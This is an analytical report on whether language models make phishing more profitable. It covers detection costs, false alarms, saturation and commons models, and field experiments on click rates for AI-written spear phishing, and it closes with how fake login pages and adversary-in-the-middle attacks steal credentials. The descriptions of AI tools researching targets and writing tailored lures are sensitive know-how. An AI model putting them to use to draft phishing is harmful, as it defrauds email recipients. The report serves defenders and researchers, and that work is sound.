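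Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails would cost $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus, or less than a cent per email. But the defender has to check legitimate mail too. If one email in a thousand is phishing, the defender pays about $3 to $9 for each phishing email, while the attacker pays about four cents to write it. A mail system could reduce the cost by running cheaper checks first and giving the model only the doubtful cases.

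Whether screening is worth the price depends on how much phishing a company receives and how often clicks lead to losses. If 0.6% of clicks lead to losses, Heiding and colleagues calculate that screening pays for itself once phishing makes up between 0.69% and 2.56% of all mail, depending on the model. If 7.9% do, the range is 0.05% to 0.19%. These estimates combine the prices of newer models with detection rates from the earlier tests, and they leave out the cost of false alarms.

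### Why a small false-alarm rate is still a problem

Legitimate emails greatly outnumber phishing, so even an accurate detector can flag more legitimate emails than phishing ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, 100 of them phishing. A detector that catches 97% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail would catch 97 phishing emails and flag 999 legitimate ones, about ten false alarms for each phishing email caught.

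The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with 100,000 emails. The second row uses Litvak's figures, and the rates in the other rows are illustrative.

| Phishing share of mail | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged | True catches | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% | 97 | 999 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% | 94 | 3,796 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.1% | 97 | 100 | 1 |
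| 1% | 97% | 1% | 970 | 990 | 1 |

A company that blocked every flagged email in the first row would lose hundreds of genuine invoices, contracts and questions from customers. If it sent the flagged emails to its security staff instead, the staff would spend most of their time on harmless mail. Mail systems therefore need strong evidence before they block a message, so phishing that looks only slightly suspicious can get through. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help this company much more than catching the last 3% of phishing.

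One way to reduce false alarms is to give the model more than the email itself. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) notes that language models used alone often flag too much legitimate mail. Its proposed system also gives the model some of the recipient's past legitimate emails and the current reputation of the domains and links. A request to change a supplier's bank details may look normal on its own, but suspicious next to two years of invoices that all used the same account.

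The last row of the table has ten times as much phishing, and the same detector raises about one false alarm per catch instead of ten. If attackers send more phishing while legitimate mail stays the same, each alarm is more likely to be real, so the company has more reason to pay for screening and act on what it finds.

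## Why extra attacks can bring smaller returns

Attacks reach saturation when extra attempts add few or no further compromises. One cause is better screening in response to more phishing. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which models attacks on future mobile networks, lists others, including short attack windows, limits on sending rates, too few people to run the attack, and the falling value of reusing the same flaw.

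### How a campaign wears itself out

Sending more mail uses up domains and network addresses faster, because providers lower the reputation of senders who draw complaints. Replacing a domain or address costs more than rewriting the message, which *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) describes as an economic regularity.

Returns shrink if heavier sending gets each domain blocked sooner, or if the attacker runs out of cheap domains and has to hijack accounts with a good record instead. Needing more domains doesn't shrink returns by itself. If each domain delivers 2,000 messages before providers block it, delivering ten times as many messages takes ten times as many domains, and the cost per message stays the same.

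User reports can set a firmer limit. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports the fake password-reset email, and the mail provider blocks the campaign everywhere after ten reports. On average, about 10,000 people will receive the email before the block, whether the attacker planned to send 20,000 copies or two million. The attacker can avoid this limit by sending everything before the provider reacts, though a sudden burst of mail is suspicious. He can also have a language model vary the text, but this works only if nothing else connects the messages.

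Reporting an attack protects other targets only if the information reaches them. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI and the defender has many points of entry to protect. If everything the defender learns at one point improves detection at all the others, extra entry points give the attacker no advantage. If nothing carries over and the defender has to spread the same effort across all of them, the protection at each point shrinks towards zero as their number grows. A single company can connect attacks on its own systems, but it can't recognise a campaign that sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, though a large mail provider might. Bono argues that companies invest too little in sharing such information because most of the benefit goes to others.

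Defenders also concentrate on whatever is common or well known. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attempts to exploit software flaws and concluded that immediately disclosing a flaw to the public makes security providers more vigilant and limits the volume of attacks that use it. They thought attackers might then turn to organisations without such a provider, so attacks could fall among protected customers and rise elsewhere.

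There is some evidence of saturation among criminals who use AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found that AI had mainly affected areas that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams. It also reported that saturation, along with the safeguards built into AI models, was helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing. But the study left out organised crime groups and states, and forum posts can't be used to count victims.

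### Many attackers after the same victims

Most people ignore most security advice and are still not hacked in any given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) asked why. They cited a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, along with estimates that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

Florêncio and Herley start from the attacker's average return. Someone who attacks a million people pays to attack all of them, including those who resist. If most people take a precaution, the attack may lose money overall. In that case nobody runs it, and the few who didn't take the precaution escape too. They call this a "sum-of-efforts" defence, in contrast to the usual idea that security is only as strong as its weakest link.

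They give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives one bank account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each receives on average a hundredth of the money. The average is the same whether they share the money or the first attacker takes it all and locks the others out.

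This competition makes the easiest victims less valuable than they look. If attackers all have the same independent chance of fooling someone, the expected number who succeed is that chance times the number of attackers. With 100 attackers, anyone who has more than a 1% chance of falling for each attack will on average fall for more than one. An older spyware study that Florêncio and Herley cite found similar overlap, with at least one other infection on 71.8% of the computers infected with a program called eZula.

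Overlap also makes the number of successful attacks a poor measure of the number of victims. About 2% of accounts in one large leak used one of the ten most common passwords. If the same were true elsewhere and 100 attackers tried those ten passwords on the same million accounts, they would log in successfully two million times but have only 20,000 victims. Phishing is less predictable than guessing passwords, since someone who ignores one email may fall for another on a busy day. A later attacker will find some new victims, but fewer than the first.

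AI weakens part of this argument. The dog's-name attack fails partly because looking up a million dogs' names costs more than they are worth, and language models make this research much cheaper. At four cents a person, about the cost of each researched email in Heiding and colleagues' study, researching a million people would still cost $40,000 and yield only one bank account. But if AI could also find the dog's name and the bank username for 10% of users each, instead of 1%, the same money would yield 100 accounts at $400 each. The attack might then be profitable, at least until other attackers copied it.

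### Phishing as a tragedy of the commons

A tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, can happen when many people use a resource that nobody controls. Each person takes as much as benefits them, and together they ruin it. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies the economics of open fishing grounds to phishing.

In their model, the fish are "phishable dollars", the money that phishers could steal. Once one phisher steals a dollar, no other can, and the victim is likely to guard the rest of her money more carefully. Let *X* be the size of the pool of these dollars, *f(X)* the rate at which it grows back and *H* the amount stolen per unit time. The pool then changes at the rate *f(X)* − *mH*, where *m* ≥ 1 accounts for victims' extra caution. Phishers can keep stealing at a steady rate only if *H* = *f(X)*/*m*, so that the pool regrows as fast as they deplete it.

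More phishing means a smaller pool. With no phishing, the take is zero. It rises with effort up to a peak, then falls as phishers deplete the pool faster than it can recover. A simple curve with this shape is

**Y = 10E − E²**

where *Y* is the total take and *E* the total effort of all phishers. The numbers are invented, and the peak is at *E* = 5.

Anyone can take up phishing, so newcomers arrive as long as the average take per unit of effort, *Y*/*E* = 10 − *E*, is higher than the cost per unit, *c*. That cost includes what a phisher could have earned doing something else. Entry stops at *E* = 10 − *c*, where the total take is *c*(10 − *c*).

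| Cost per unit of effort | Total effort | Total take |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

If a new tool cuts the cost from 4 to 1, phishers put in 50% more effort and steal less than half as much. The first users make a profit, which attracts others until the profit is gone. Herley and Florêncio therefore took the growing volume of phishing as a sign of failure. In *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley told Dark Reading that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return, because low-skill jobs pay poorly.

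In the same model, a lower cost raises the total take when effort is below the peak. If the cost falls from 8 to 5, effort rises from 2 to 5 and the total take rises from 16 to 25. Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing could settle below the peak only if something kept newcomers out, or if the effort needed to reach the peak cost more than it brought in. They thought phishing had already passed the peak because a survey by the research firm Gartner had found that 66% of people had received phishing emails.

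That evidence is about phishing in general. Before language models, spear phishing took enough work to keep newcomers out and costs high, so it may well not have reached the point where more attacks stop increasing the total amount stolen. If so, cheaper spear phishing could increase that total even if cheaper generic phishing does not.

The prediction that phishers' total take will fall assumes that a depleted pool of money grows back slowly, as a depleted fish stock does. That is doubtful, because fish need other fish to breed, while salaries arrive in bank accounts however much phishers stole last month. If the pool refills at a steady rate, the take levels off instead of falling. Cutting the cost from 4 to 1 would then quadruple phishers' effort and leave the total take unchanged. For the take to fall, something else would have to change, such as people becoming so wary that they stop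 trusting email.

The example also assumes that AI changes only the cost. If AI also makes phishing more convincing, the whole curve rises. With *Y* = 15*E* − *E*² and a cost of 4, effort settles at 11 and the take is 44, compared with 24 before. If the cost also falls to 1, the take is 14. The result depends on how much AI improves the attacks and how much it reduces their total cost, which includes writing, infrastructure, and the work of turning access into money. Herley argued that the total cost can never be zero, because criminals would then attack everyone continuously and spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

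Phishers may also take time to respond to high profits, though Herley and Florêncio expected the delay to be short. They pointed to the Klondike gold rush, in which more than 100,000 people set out within six months of the news reaching Seattle in July 1897, and miners had taken most of the gold by the summer of 1899. Phishing may even attract more people than its profits justify, because stories of easy money draw in newcomers who overestimate what they will earn, and experienced criminals can make money by selling them tools and services.

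In a reply on a security mailing list, Moriarty (2009) criticized the theory, pointing out that people in many developing countries can live well on less than the American minimum wage. The model already allows for this, because phishers with lower costs drive out those with higher ones. But Moriarty's point does mean that low pay won't necessarily make people stop phishing.

Readers of *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012), a Schneier on Security blog post that quoted Herley and Florêncio's work, raised two stronger objections. One argued that criminals' profits are a poor measure of the harm they do. A thief who breaks a $400 car window and does another $200 of damage to get a $200 radio costs the owner $800, even if he sells the radio for $50. Another reader argued that organised groups commit much of cybercrime, and that these groups profit from newcomers by selling them services.

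Herley and Florêncio largely agree with the first objection, writing that the loss of trust in email and online commerce matters more than the stolen money. On the second objection, Herley said in 2010 that mass attacks still bring professionals high profits, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. The model predicts phishers' average earnings, and a few groups can earn far more.

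### When one compromise is enough

Saturation can also happen within a single organisation. An attacker who wants to steal a company's files may need only one employee's account. If each message has a probability *x* of producing a compromise and the messages succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

**1 − (1 − x)^n**

Florêncio and Herley use a formula of this kind for a person who faces several types of attack. In the table below, *x* is 0.1%, an illustrative figure. The last column shows results without the independence assumption. In that case, the company's filter has a 90% chance of stopping the whole campaign, and if it fails, each message has a 1% chance of success. The average chance of success for each message is still 0.1%.

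| Messages | Expected compromises | Chance of at least one, if messages are independent | Chance of at least one, if the filter stops all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 50 | almost 100% | 10% |

If messages succeed or fail independently, sending 5,000 instead of 500 can greatly raise the chance of compromising at least one account, but sending 50,000 instead of 5,000 barely changes it. The expected number of compromised accounts keeps rising, so the extra messages can still be profitable for a criminal who makes money from each account, but they add little for an attacker who only needs one way in.

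Messages in the same campaign are rarely independent, because they pass through the same filter and one employee's report can warn everyone else. In the last column, the chance of a compromise never exceeds 10%, however many messages the attacker sends. Dividing 5,000 messages among ten campaigns that the filter screens separately would raise the chance to about 65%.

On these numbers, large organisations may gain little safety from phishing being expensive, because attackers could already afford enough attempts. If each employee at a company of 5,000 received one message, and each message succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one compromise would be 99.3%. A second message to each employee would raise it to 99.995%.

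Extra attacks may achieve more when they target small organisations. If the attacker sends the second 5,000 messages to 500 firms with ten employees each, and each firm has about a 1% chance of a compromise, about five more firms will lose an account on average. Cheaper attacks can therefore produce more victims by reaching new organisations, even where extra attacks on existing targets achieve almost nothing.

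Generic phishing already reached small firms, so this applies mainly to attacks that used to need work on each target. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people and so has to choose victims of above-average value. Similarly, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that an attack on a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. Attackers have therefore had to target widely used programs to recover their costs.

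AI may change this by taking over the work on each target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations with weak defences, argues that attackers will no longer need a person to supervise every attack. It predicts that this will matter most when many targets become available at once, for example when someone posts a large batch of stolen passwords.

Cheaper attacks also require stronger defences to deter them. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks become unprofitable when the defender's chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of an attack and *b* the gain from a successful one. If a small firm is worth $100 to an attacker and each attempt costs $10, the firm needs to block just over 90% of attempts to make attacking it unprofitable. If the cost falls to $1, it has to block more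 than 99%. Larger companies' defences could also push attackers towards smaller firms. Bono suggests that some of companies' security spending merely redirects attackers to others, though he hasn't derived this formally.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that defenders do not change what they do as attacks become cheaper. But AI also makes some defences cheaper. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' efforts together helps attackers at first and defenders later.

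In one model, an attacker and a defender each search at random for flaws in a software system, and the attacker can only use flaws that the defender hasn't found. If the system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if both find all ten, the attacker has none to use.

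Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full protection at any one point must almost always stop an attack there.
- The defender must be able to protect every point fully by investing enough.
- At lower levels of investment, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and succeed to some degree if it gets through at any of them.

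They argue that missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition. Defensive missiles sometimes miss, and a ship can't fire enough of them to close every gap without their getting in each other's way. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many of the attacker's missiles hit the ship, so extra investment keeps helping the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work. Phishing attackers clearly have gaps to exploit, but defenders may not be able to close them all, because companies hire new employees, attackers register new domains, and even careful people can make mistakes. A defence that stops stolen passwords from working could come closer to full protection than one that depends on everyone recognising every phishing email.

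The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that keep appearing and wait in a queue to be fixed while attackers exploit them. It found that speeding up both sides by the same proportion can make defenders worse off, and that the risk can even grow without limit. This can happen because the speed-up moves the bottleneck in the defence, for example from finding flaws to fixing them. If a company's AI finds 50 flaws a week but its staff can safely fix only ten, the list of unfixed flaws grows by 40 every week.

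## Whether people fall for AI-written messages more often

AI could also help attackers by raising the click rate *p*. In experiments, click rates for harmless AI-written phishing emails range from under 4% to 56%, depending on who received them, what they offered and what the recipients expected.

Some of these experiments compared an AI's tailored emails with ordinary spam, which tests the effects of the writer and the tailoring together. The two are separate, since people can also write tailored emails and an AI can write generic ones.

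### The experiment behind the 54% figure

In the best-known study, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people with university ties through flyers and mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly divided them into four groups. The control group received an email adapted from real spam, and the second group received one written by human experts on persuasion. An AI tool using Claude 3.5 Sonnet researched and wrote the third group's emails on its own. The same tool produced the fourth group's emails, but the researchers could correct them before they were sent.

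The table shows the results, with the numbers of people and clicks inferred from the published percentages. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true click rates consistent with so few observations.

| Email | People | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
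| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

The gap between the AI emails and the spam is too large to be a fluke, but its size is very uncertain. If two more people who got the spam had clicked, the AI's emails would have drawn 2.8 times as many clicks as the spam instead of 4.7 times. The AI and the human experts had almost identical click rates, but with groups this small, the AI could really be 25 percentage points better or worse.

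The volunteers also had more reason to click than someone who gets an unexpected offer from a stranger, because they had signed up for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails. They didn't know that these would be phishing or that anyone would track their clicks. The sign-up form also asked for each person's affiliation and field of work, which helped the AI tool find the right person online. The tool produced accurate and sufficient profiles in 88% of cases, and would probably do worse if it started with only an email address.

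The control email was weak. It advertised a research workshop that charged a fee, and the researchers had toned down its text until email programs stopped blocking it. The experts' email offered a place on a research project at a top university, which would appeal more to students and researchers regardless of who wrote it. Heiding and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of people to click on the control email, but 12% did. They took this as a sign that crude phishing still works, though the study's setting may also have raised clicks in every group.

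The experts' email was also less targeted than full spear phishing. They wrote one message about a cross-disciplinary project and sent it to everyone in their group, addressing each person by name. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link mistakenly extended over the last 25 words of the email. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that individually researched AI emails did about as well as one good shared email, but it didn't compare them with emails that a person had tailored to each recipient.

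In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and up to 79% on emails written by people, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues. AI seems to have caught up since then, mostly because the click rate for human-written emails fell by 25 points, while the rate for AI-written emails rose by ten. The emails and participants differed between experiments, so neither change is a reliable measure of progress.

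The 2024 results reached a much larger audience through Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025), a summary of the company's yearly Digital Defense Report, gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts, which it calls a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats the report's estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Both click rates and the profit estimate match those of Heiding and colleagues, who got the 50 from their profit model, so Microsoft was almost certainly quoting their experiment.

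Readers could easily miss that. An endnote in Microsoft's summary attributes its data, unless otherwise stated, to the company's incident response team, so the 54% looks like a measurement of real attacks. Some coverage also left out the human experts. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compared AI phishing with "human ones", although the experts' email had done as well as the AI's.

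### A test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger test at a German university with 7,741 employees. They found public information online about 4,010 of them. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote tailored emails, such as conference invitations, to 3,310 of these people. For each person, the models turned the top five search results into a profile and chose a suitable sender. A senior researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100 people by hand, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email.

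Everyone else received a generic email. Half got a human-written request to change a password, and half got an invitation to a staff survey written by GPT-4o.

The employees knew an exercise was coming. A week before the first phishing emails, they received a briefing with instructions to delete suspicious messages and a link to training material. The sending server was on the spam filter's allow-list, so the click rates measure only how people reacted to the emails.

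| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the AI's tailored emails because they divided by the number of emails sent, whereas they divided by the number delivered for the other emails. With either denominator, the AI's generic email did no better than the person's. If AI gives phishers an advantage here, it is that AI makes tailored emails cheaper to write.

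The researchers' main finding is that tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.74. This figure seems to include the hand-written spear phishing, because it equals the rate for all tailored emails (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic ones (3.9%). It also compares different kinds of people, because tailored emails could go only to people with public information about them, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. People with public information were easier to fool even with generic emails. They clicked on 5.9% of them, compared with 3.6% for the rest.

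A fairer comparison is possible because the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. They divided people by the length of the profile that the models had produced:

| Public information | Tailored, AI | Generic, AI | Generic, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

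Among these people, the AI's tailored emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as its generic email and 2.1 times as many as the generic email written by a person. The first ratio is uncertain because only 18 people clicked on the AI's generic email. If tailoring had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 15. Combining the two generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tailoring therefore probably increases clicks, but by less than the headline result.

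A 1.5-fold gain in clicks would disappear if mail systems delivered a third fewer of the tailored emails, and a 4.5-fold gain would disappear if they delivered 78% fewer.

Tailoring made little difference to the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted from the facts that would have made an email convincing. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the model reused 17% of the words in the profile in the typical email to this group, compared with 18% in the other two groups.

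People with long profiles may be harder to fool in general, perhaps because they get more unsolicited invitations. They also clicked on generic emails slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, cheap tailoring may work worst on the prominent people spear phishers have traditionally targeted.

The hand-written emails did more than twice as well as the AI-written ones, even though the person writing them had to use the same kind of public information and choose from the same invented senders. This suggests that the models were the weak point. Czybik and colleagues chose models that an attacker could run privately. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was much smaller than the leading commercial models. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

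Stronger models might therefore close the gap, and the result from Heiding and colleagues is consistent with that. But neither experiment compared a leading model with a person who had researched each recipient. A single phishing expert wrote the 100 emails in the German experiment, so an ordinary criminal might do worse.

### What the email asks for

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at an American university with about 9,000 employees. The emails seemed to come from inside the university, as if an attacker had hijacked a colleague's account. People wrote the emails for October 2023 and GPT-4 wrote those for November. The researchers recorded whether recipients clicked and whether they then entered data on the page that opened.

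| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data | Clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supervisor asks for pictures | 4,539 | 37.5% | 7.7% | 21% |
| AI: supervisor asks for holiday party ideas | 6,070 | 22.8% | 10.0% | 44% |
| Person: urgent request from human resources | 4,317 | 15.1% | 6.8% | 45% |
| AI: new food options on campus | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 5% |

The supervisor email written by a person drew more clicks, but the AI's email led more people to enter data. A study that counted only clicks would therefore have misjudged which email was more useful to an attacker who wants passwords.

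The table can't show whether the AI wrote better or worse than people, because the topic and the month changed along with the author. Topic seems to matter a lot. From January to September, when people wrote all the emails, the monthly click rate ranged from 2.3% for password resets and payment updates to 12.4% for internal voicemail and retirement plan notices. The AI's menu email probably failed because few people feel a need to look at a menu.

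Using the recipient's name didn't help. GPT-4 wrote two versions of the party email, and 20.1% of recipients clicked on the one that used their first name, compared with 25.6% for the one that began "Hi Team". Almost equal shares entered data, at 9.8% and 10.2%. Both versions appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, which may have mattered more. To copy this, an attacker would need to know who reports to whom and have a sending address that looked internal, and a language model can't provide either just by writing well.

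Czybik and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Weinz and others with 36,699 participants. Click rates on its AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and in some cases were higher than those for traditional phishing. As at the American university, the emails came from fixed templates, so the experiment didn't test emails tailored to individuals.

Older people may react differently from university staff. In 2025 the news agency Reuters, working with Heiding, sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% of them clicked. The test didn't include human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written scams can fool older people but not whether they do so more often than human-written ones.

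### Repeated attempts and leaked passwords

The largest dataset comes from Pistachio, a phishing-training company that sent 2.47 million simulated attacks to employees of 1,288 organisations over a year. Pistachio's *New report* bases its findings on the 123,692 users in the 648 organisations with complete records. It shows how clicks relate to leaked passwords but doesn't compare AI-written emails with human-written ones.

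On their first simulated attack, 1.57% of users gave away their credentials. Over the whole year, 28.5% of IT staff clicked on at least one email, as did 41.3% of users in the worst department. Attackers who keep trying can fool many people even if each message fools few. This supports the volume argument at the click stage, provided the later messages still reach the inbox.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41% between the six-month and 12-month stages of the training programme. The share of clicks that led to a leak therefore fell by about a fifth. If the same happened in real attacks, counting clicks alone would understate the improvement.

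Training may not have caused these changes. The two stages cover overlapping but different groups of people and organisations. Users received an average of 3.5 simulated attacks at the six-month stage and 2.8 at the 12-month stage. If the reported falls are in actions per person, clicks per email fell by only about 9% and leaks per email by about 26%.

A falling click rate can also mean that employees have learned to recognise the company's test emails. Pogorelec notes that clicks rose during the first six months as the tests became harder and more frequent. Pistachio rated about half of the emails as hard from six months onwards, so easier tests probably don't explain the later fall.

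### How much training helps

If AI makes phishing more convincing, one response is to train people to recognise it, but the evidence that training works is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found training effective and three that found little effect.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Over eight months of simulated phishing, trained employees did only slightly better than untrained ones. Geller reports in *Why security awareness training doesn't work* (2025) that companies have built their security strategies around simulations and educational webinars that research shows are ineffective.

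The American university assigned training to the 646 people who had entered data in the October exercise, then sent them the AI-written emails in November. Of those who received the supervisor email with their first name, 24.5% entered data again, compared with 9.8% of all recipients. Galiopoulos and colleagues concluded that the university needed more effective training.

But these people received the training because they had just fallen for phishing, so they were probably already more vulnerable than their colleagues. Without the training, their rate might have been even higher. To find out, the university would have had to leave some of them untrained and compare the two groups, much as Ho and colleagues did with a whole workforce.

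At the German university, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the hand-written password email, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two similar exercises the year before. Czybik and colleagues think employees may have become more alert, but note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. Even if employees were more alert, one in ten people still clicked on a tailored email written by a small model.

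Employees can still help stop an attack that fools some of them. Galiopoulos and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 participants at one company, in which fewer people fell for phishing when emails carried warnings, and employees collectively detected phishing by reporting it.

### Why ratings are not success rates

Some researchers, such as Francia and colleagues, ask people to judge phishing emails instead of secretly sending them any. Czybik and colleagues describe another such study, in which 160 students often mistook AI-written emails for legitimate ones. These judgments can't substitute for click rates.

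For one thing, participants in a rating study read every email, while people at work ignore many. At the American university, 57% of recipients opened the AI-written supervisor emails, and 40% of those who opened them clicked. Even if every reader had found the email convincing, no more than 57% of recipients could have clicked. Some people who believe an email about party planning also don't click because the topic doesn't interest them.

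Participants who know that a study is about phishing look for signs of it, which may make them more suspicious than they would be at work. But they also risk nothing by saying that they would click. These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers cannot simply convert a rating into a click rate.

The emails people rate as most plausible may not be the ones that draw the most clicks. Czybik and colleagues asked people who had clicked to rate the email's plausibility from 1 to 6. The AI's tailored emails averaged 4.1 and its generic email 4.8, although the tailored emails had drawn far more clicks. This reversal may mean nothing, because only 19 people completed the survey and it excluded everyone who hadn't clicked. Even a larger survey of people who clicked would be a poor guide to how many people an email will fool.

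### What would change these rates in a real attack

The 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found is probably low for an unprepared workforce. Real attackers don't announce their campaigns, and an earlier field experiment cited in the paper found that people clicked more when nobody had warned them. Attackers can also use stronger models than the study did, and the 24% rate for hand-written emails shows that there was room for improvement. A hijacked internal account could raise the rate further.

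Other conditions would lower the number of clicks in real attacks. Filters would stop some emails, which they couldn't do in the German experiment. Heiding and colleagues' emails did face ordinary filters, but the researchers dropped the texts the filters blocked. Their volunteers had also agreed to receive emails from strangers, unlike real targets.

Click rates could also fall as tailored phishing becomes common. All of these experiments measured reactions to one or a few emails, and they took place when most people still saw little tailored phishing. An email that mentions someone's latest project may convince them that the sender knows them, but it will probably be less convincing once they receive several such emails a week from strangers.

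The effect of AI on clicks is therefore likely to vary with the target and over time. The best estimate for small models and briefed university staff is that tailoring multiplies clicks by 1.5 to 2. The 4.5-fold gain comes from volunteers who expected targeted emails, and it depends on comparison with a weak control email.

None of the experiments went as far as a compromise, because the links led to harmless pages. The table shows what each experiment counted and what it left out.

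| Study | People | What the researchers counted | Stages skipped or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Clicks | Dropped blocked texts; no password entry, account access or theft |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Clicks | Bypassed the filter and briefed recipients; no password entry, account access or theft |
| Galiopoulos and colleagues | About 9,000 university employees | Opened emails, clicks and data entered | No account access or theft |
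| Weinz and colleagues | 36,699 participants | Clicks | No account access or theft |
| Reuters | 108 older volunteers | Clicks | No account access or theft |
| Pistachio | 123,692 users | Clicks, leaked credentials and reports | No account access or theft |
| Francia and colleagues | 180 workers | What people said they would do | Every stage of a real attack |

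## From a click to a usable account or a payment

The click experiments ended at a harmless page. A real attacker still has to turn the accounts clerk's click into a working login, and then turn that login into money.

### Reaching a live page and typing something

Phishing pages don't last long. Oest and colleagues recorded a year of visits to phishing pages and found that the average campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A clerk who opens Monday's email on Wednesday may well find a dead link or a browser warning. Better writing helps with this only if it makes people click sooner, and phishers were already creating urgency long before they had language models, for example by claiming that a password expires today.

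AI may help more with replacing the pages. In *Riding the Rails*, Kleinatland, Levy and colleagues (2026) at the security company Huntress investigated attacks that ran through Railway, a hosting service whose customers can set up software by describing it to an AI. They built a test service there and found that an attacker could put one up or take it down with very little effort. They did not see the attackers use Railway's AI features.

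Even on a live page, many visitors type nothing. At the American university described earlier, between 5% and 45% of the people who clicked entered data, depending on the email. The text does matter at this step, because the reader needs a reason to log in.

### What a fake login page can steal

A password works for anyone who has it until the owner changes it, so a fake page only needs to record it. A one-time code, sent by text message or shown in an app, works once and soon expires, so a recorded code is usually useless by the time an attacker reads it.

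A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's phone, computer or security key. The user never types it. Instead, the device uses it to answer a challenge from the website, and the browser allows this only at the web address the passkey belongs to. The passkey therefore doesn't work at a lookalike address, even if the page fools the user.

Attackers get past one-time codes by stealing the session. After a login, a website gives the browser a token, a string of characters that proves the user has logged in. In an "adversary-in-the-middle" attack, a fake page relays the victim's password and code to the real site as she types them. The real site accepts them and issues a token, which the attacker keeps.

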